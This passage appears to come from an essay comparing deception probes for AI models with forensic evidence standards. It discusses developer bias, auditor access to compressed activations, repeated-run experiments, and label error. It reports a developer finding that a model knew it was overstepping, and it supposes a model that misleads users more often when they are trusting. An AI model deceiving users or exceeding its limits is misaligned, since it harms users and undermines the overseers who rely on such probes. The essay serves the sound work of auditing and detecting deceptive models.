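A regulator or customer could ask the same questions about a deception probe. Furman also writes that a judge should usually reject the output of a system that nobody can explain, but could make an exception if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. Developers of a probe could likewise earn trust by measuring its errors, even if they could not explain why it works.

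### Developers examine their own models

A crime laboratory run by the police may be too ready to incriminate a suspect. An interpretability team at an AI company works for people who want to release a product, so it may be too ready to clear its model.

Assessors of interpretability work should look for different mistakes than assessors of forensic work. Fingerprint examiners have good reason to prefer false exclusions to false identifications. A developer with the same preference would miss dangerous models more often, so assessors should pay particular attention to the detection rate and to investigations that the developer dropped.

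The developer is also more like a police laboratory examining evidence from a police shooting than one examining evidence from a burglary, because the result reflects on its own organisation. Developers do publish unwelcome findings, including Anthropic's report that Mythos 5 knew it was overstepping, but readers cannot tell what other findings a developer has left out.

In forensic science, another laboratory can sometimes retest the evidence, as happened with the DNA in Michael Clark's case in Colorado. Outsiders can rarely retest a private model this way, because they don't have its weights.

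Outsiders may not need the weights. The lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* gives probes access in levels, each adding activations from one more depth of the network. At each depth, the researchers averaged the activations over the words in a reply and reduced them to 256 numbers so that they could train smaller probes. A developer could send an auditor similar summaries. For an 80-layer model, at two bytes per number, they would take up about 41 kilobytes per reply, compared with 1.3 megabytes for the full activations on a single word fragment of Llama 3.3 70B.

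The auditor could test probes on those numbers without receiving the model. But averaging might hide a lie in one sentence of a long reply. The auditor would also have to trust that the numbers came from the right version of the model, though an accreditor's spot checks on the model itself would reduce that risk.

An auditor would need labelled examples from the model under examination as well as access to its activations. The same study tested its probes on three other types of lie, but it had data on all three for only one of its four kinds of model, Llama. For Gemma, it had data on only one type.

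### Where interpretability has the advantage

Forensic examiners often have a small sample that testing may use up, and they can't rerun a crime with one detail changed. Interpretability researchers can copy a model exactly, repeat a test thousands of times and keep a record of every input and output.

Repeated tests can separate a tool's behaviour from that of the thing it examines. Kennedy and colleagues ran 4,800 malicious files three times under the same conditions, using 60 identical virtual machines that returned to a clean state after each use. They used the results to filter out files whose behaviour varied greatly, so differences between runs were then more likely to come from the tools. An interpretability team could similarly find out whether a probe's score changes because the model wrote a different reply or because the probe is unstable on the same reply.

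Researchers can also test whether a behaviour depends on what another person believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines as if it needs to relieve itself when it actually wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. Researchers can run a much more controlled experiment on a model. If it misled a trusting user in 30% of runs and a sceptical user in 20%, about 300 runs of each version would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

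Interpretability researchers can use a copy of the network with random weights as another control. A firearms examiner has no equivalent, because they can test a different gun but can't make one that is identical except for the marks it leaves.

These advantages reduce chance errors much more than they reduce errors in the labels. Kennedy and colleagues could reset their machines perfectly, but their expected answers came from an online analysis service, which they describe as only an approximate ground truth. An interpretability team could run a probe a million times and learn precisely how often it agrees with the labels, without learning how many of them are right.
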